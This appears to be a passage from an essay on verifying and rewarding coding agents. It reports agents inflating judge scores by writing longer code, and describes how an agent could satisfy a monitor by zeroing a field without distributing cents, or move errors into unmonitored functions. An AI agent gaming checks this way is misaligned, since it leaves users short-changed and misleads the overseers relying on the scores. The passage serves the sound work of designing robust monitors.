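*The Verification Horizon* reports a test of website-building agents that gives some support for checking behaviour directly. When judges scored source code and static screenshots, the agents learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. When the judge operated the page in a browser, the agents did better on held-out tasks and code length stayed stable. That judge was a language model with a list of criteria, so the comparison is stronger evidence for running the program than for using invariants.

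Some program values are nearly as easy to adjust as written reasoning, though. Suppose the reference patch counts the spare cents in a field and reduces the count as it hands them out. A miner could report that the field is always 0 when the function returns. An agent could satisfy this monitor by setting the field to 0 without distributing the cents. Monitors on values that other code depends on are harder to satisfy this way, so they are safer to reward than monitors on internal bookkeeping.

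Google's result also affects how a designer should interpret the monitors' scores. Before training, a fall in the number of violations suggests that the code has improved. Once training penalizes violations, the number may also fall because the policy has moved its errors to unmonitored code. For example, an agent might do the division correctly in `allocate` but lose the cent in an unmonitored function that formats the invoice, so violations would fall even though the customer was still short by a cent.
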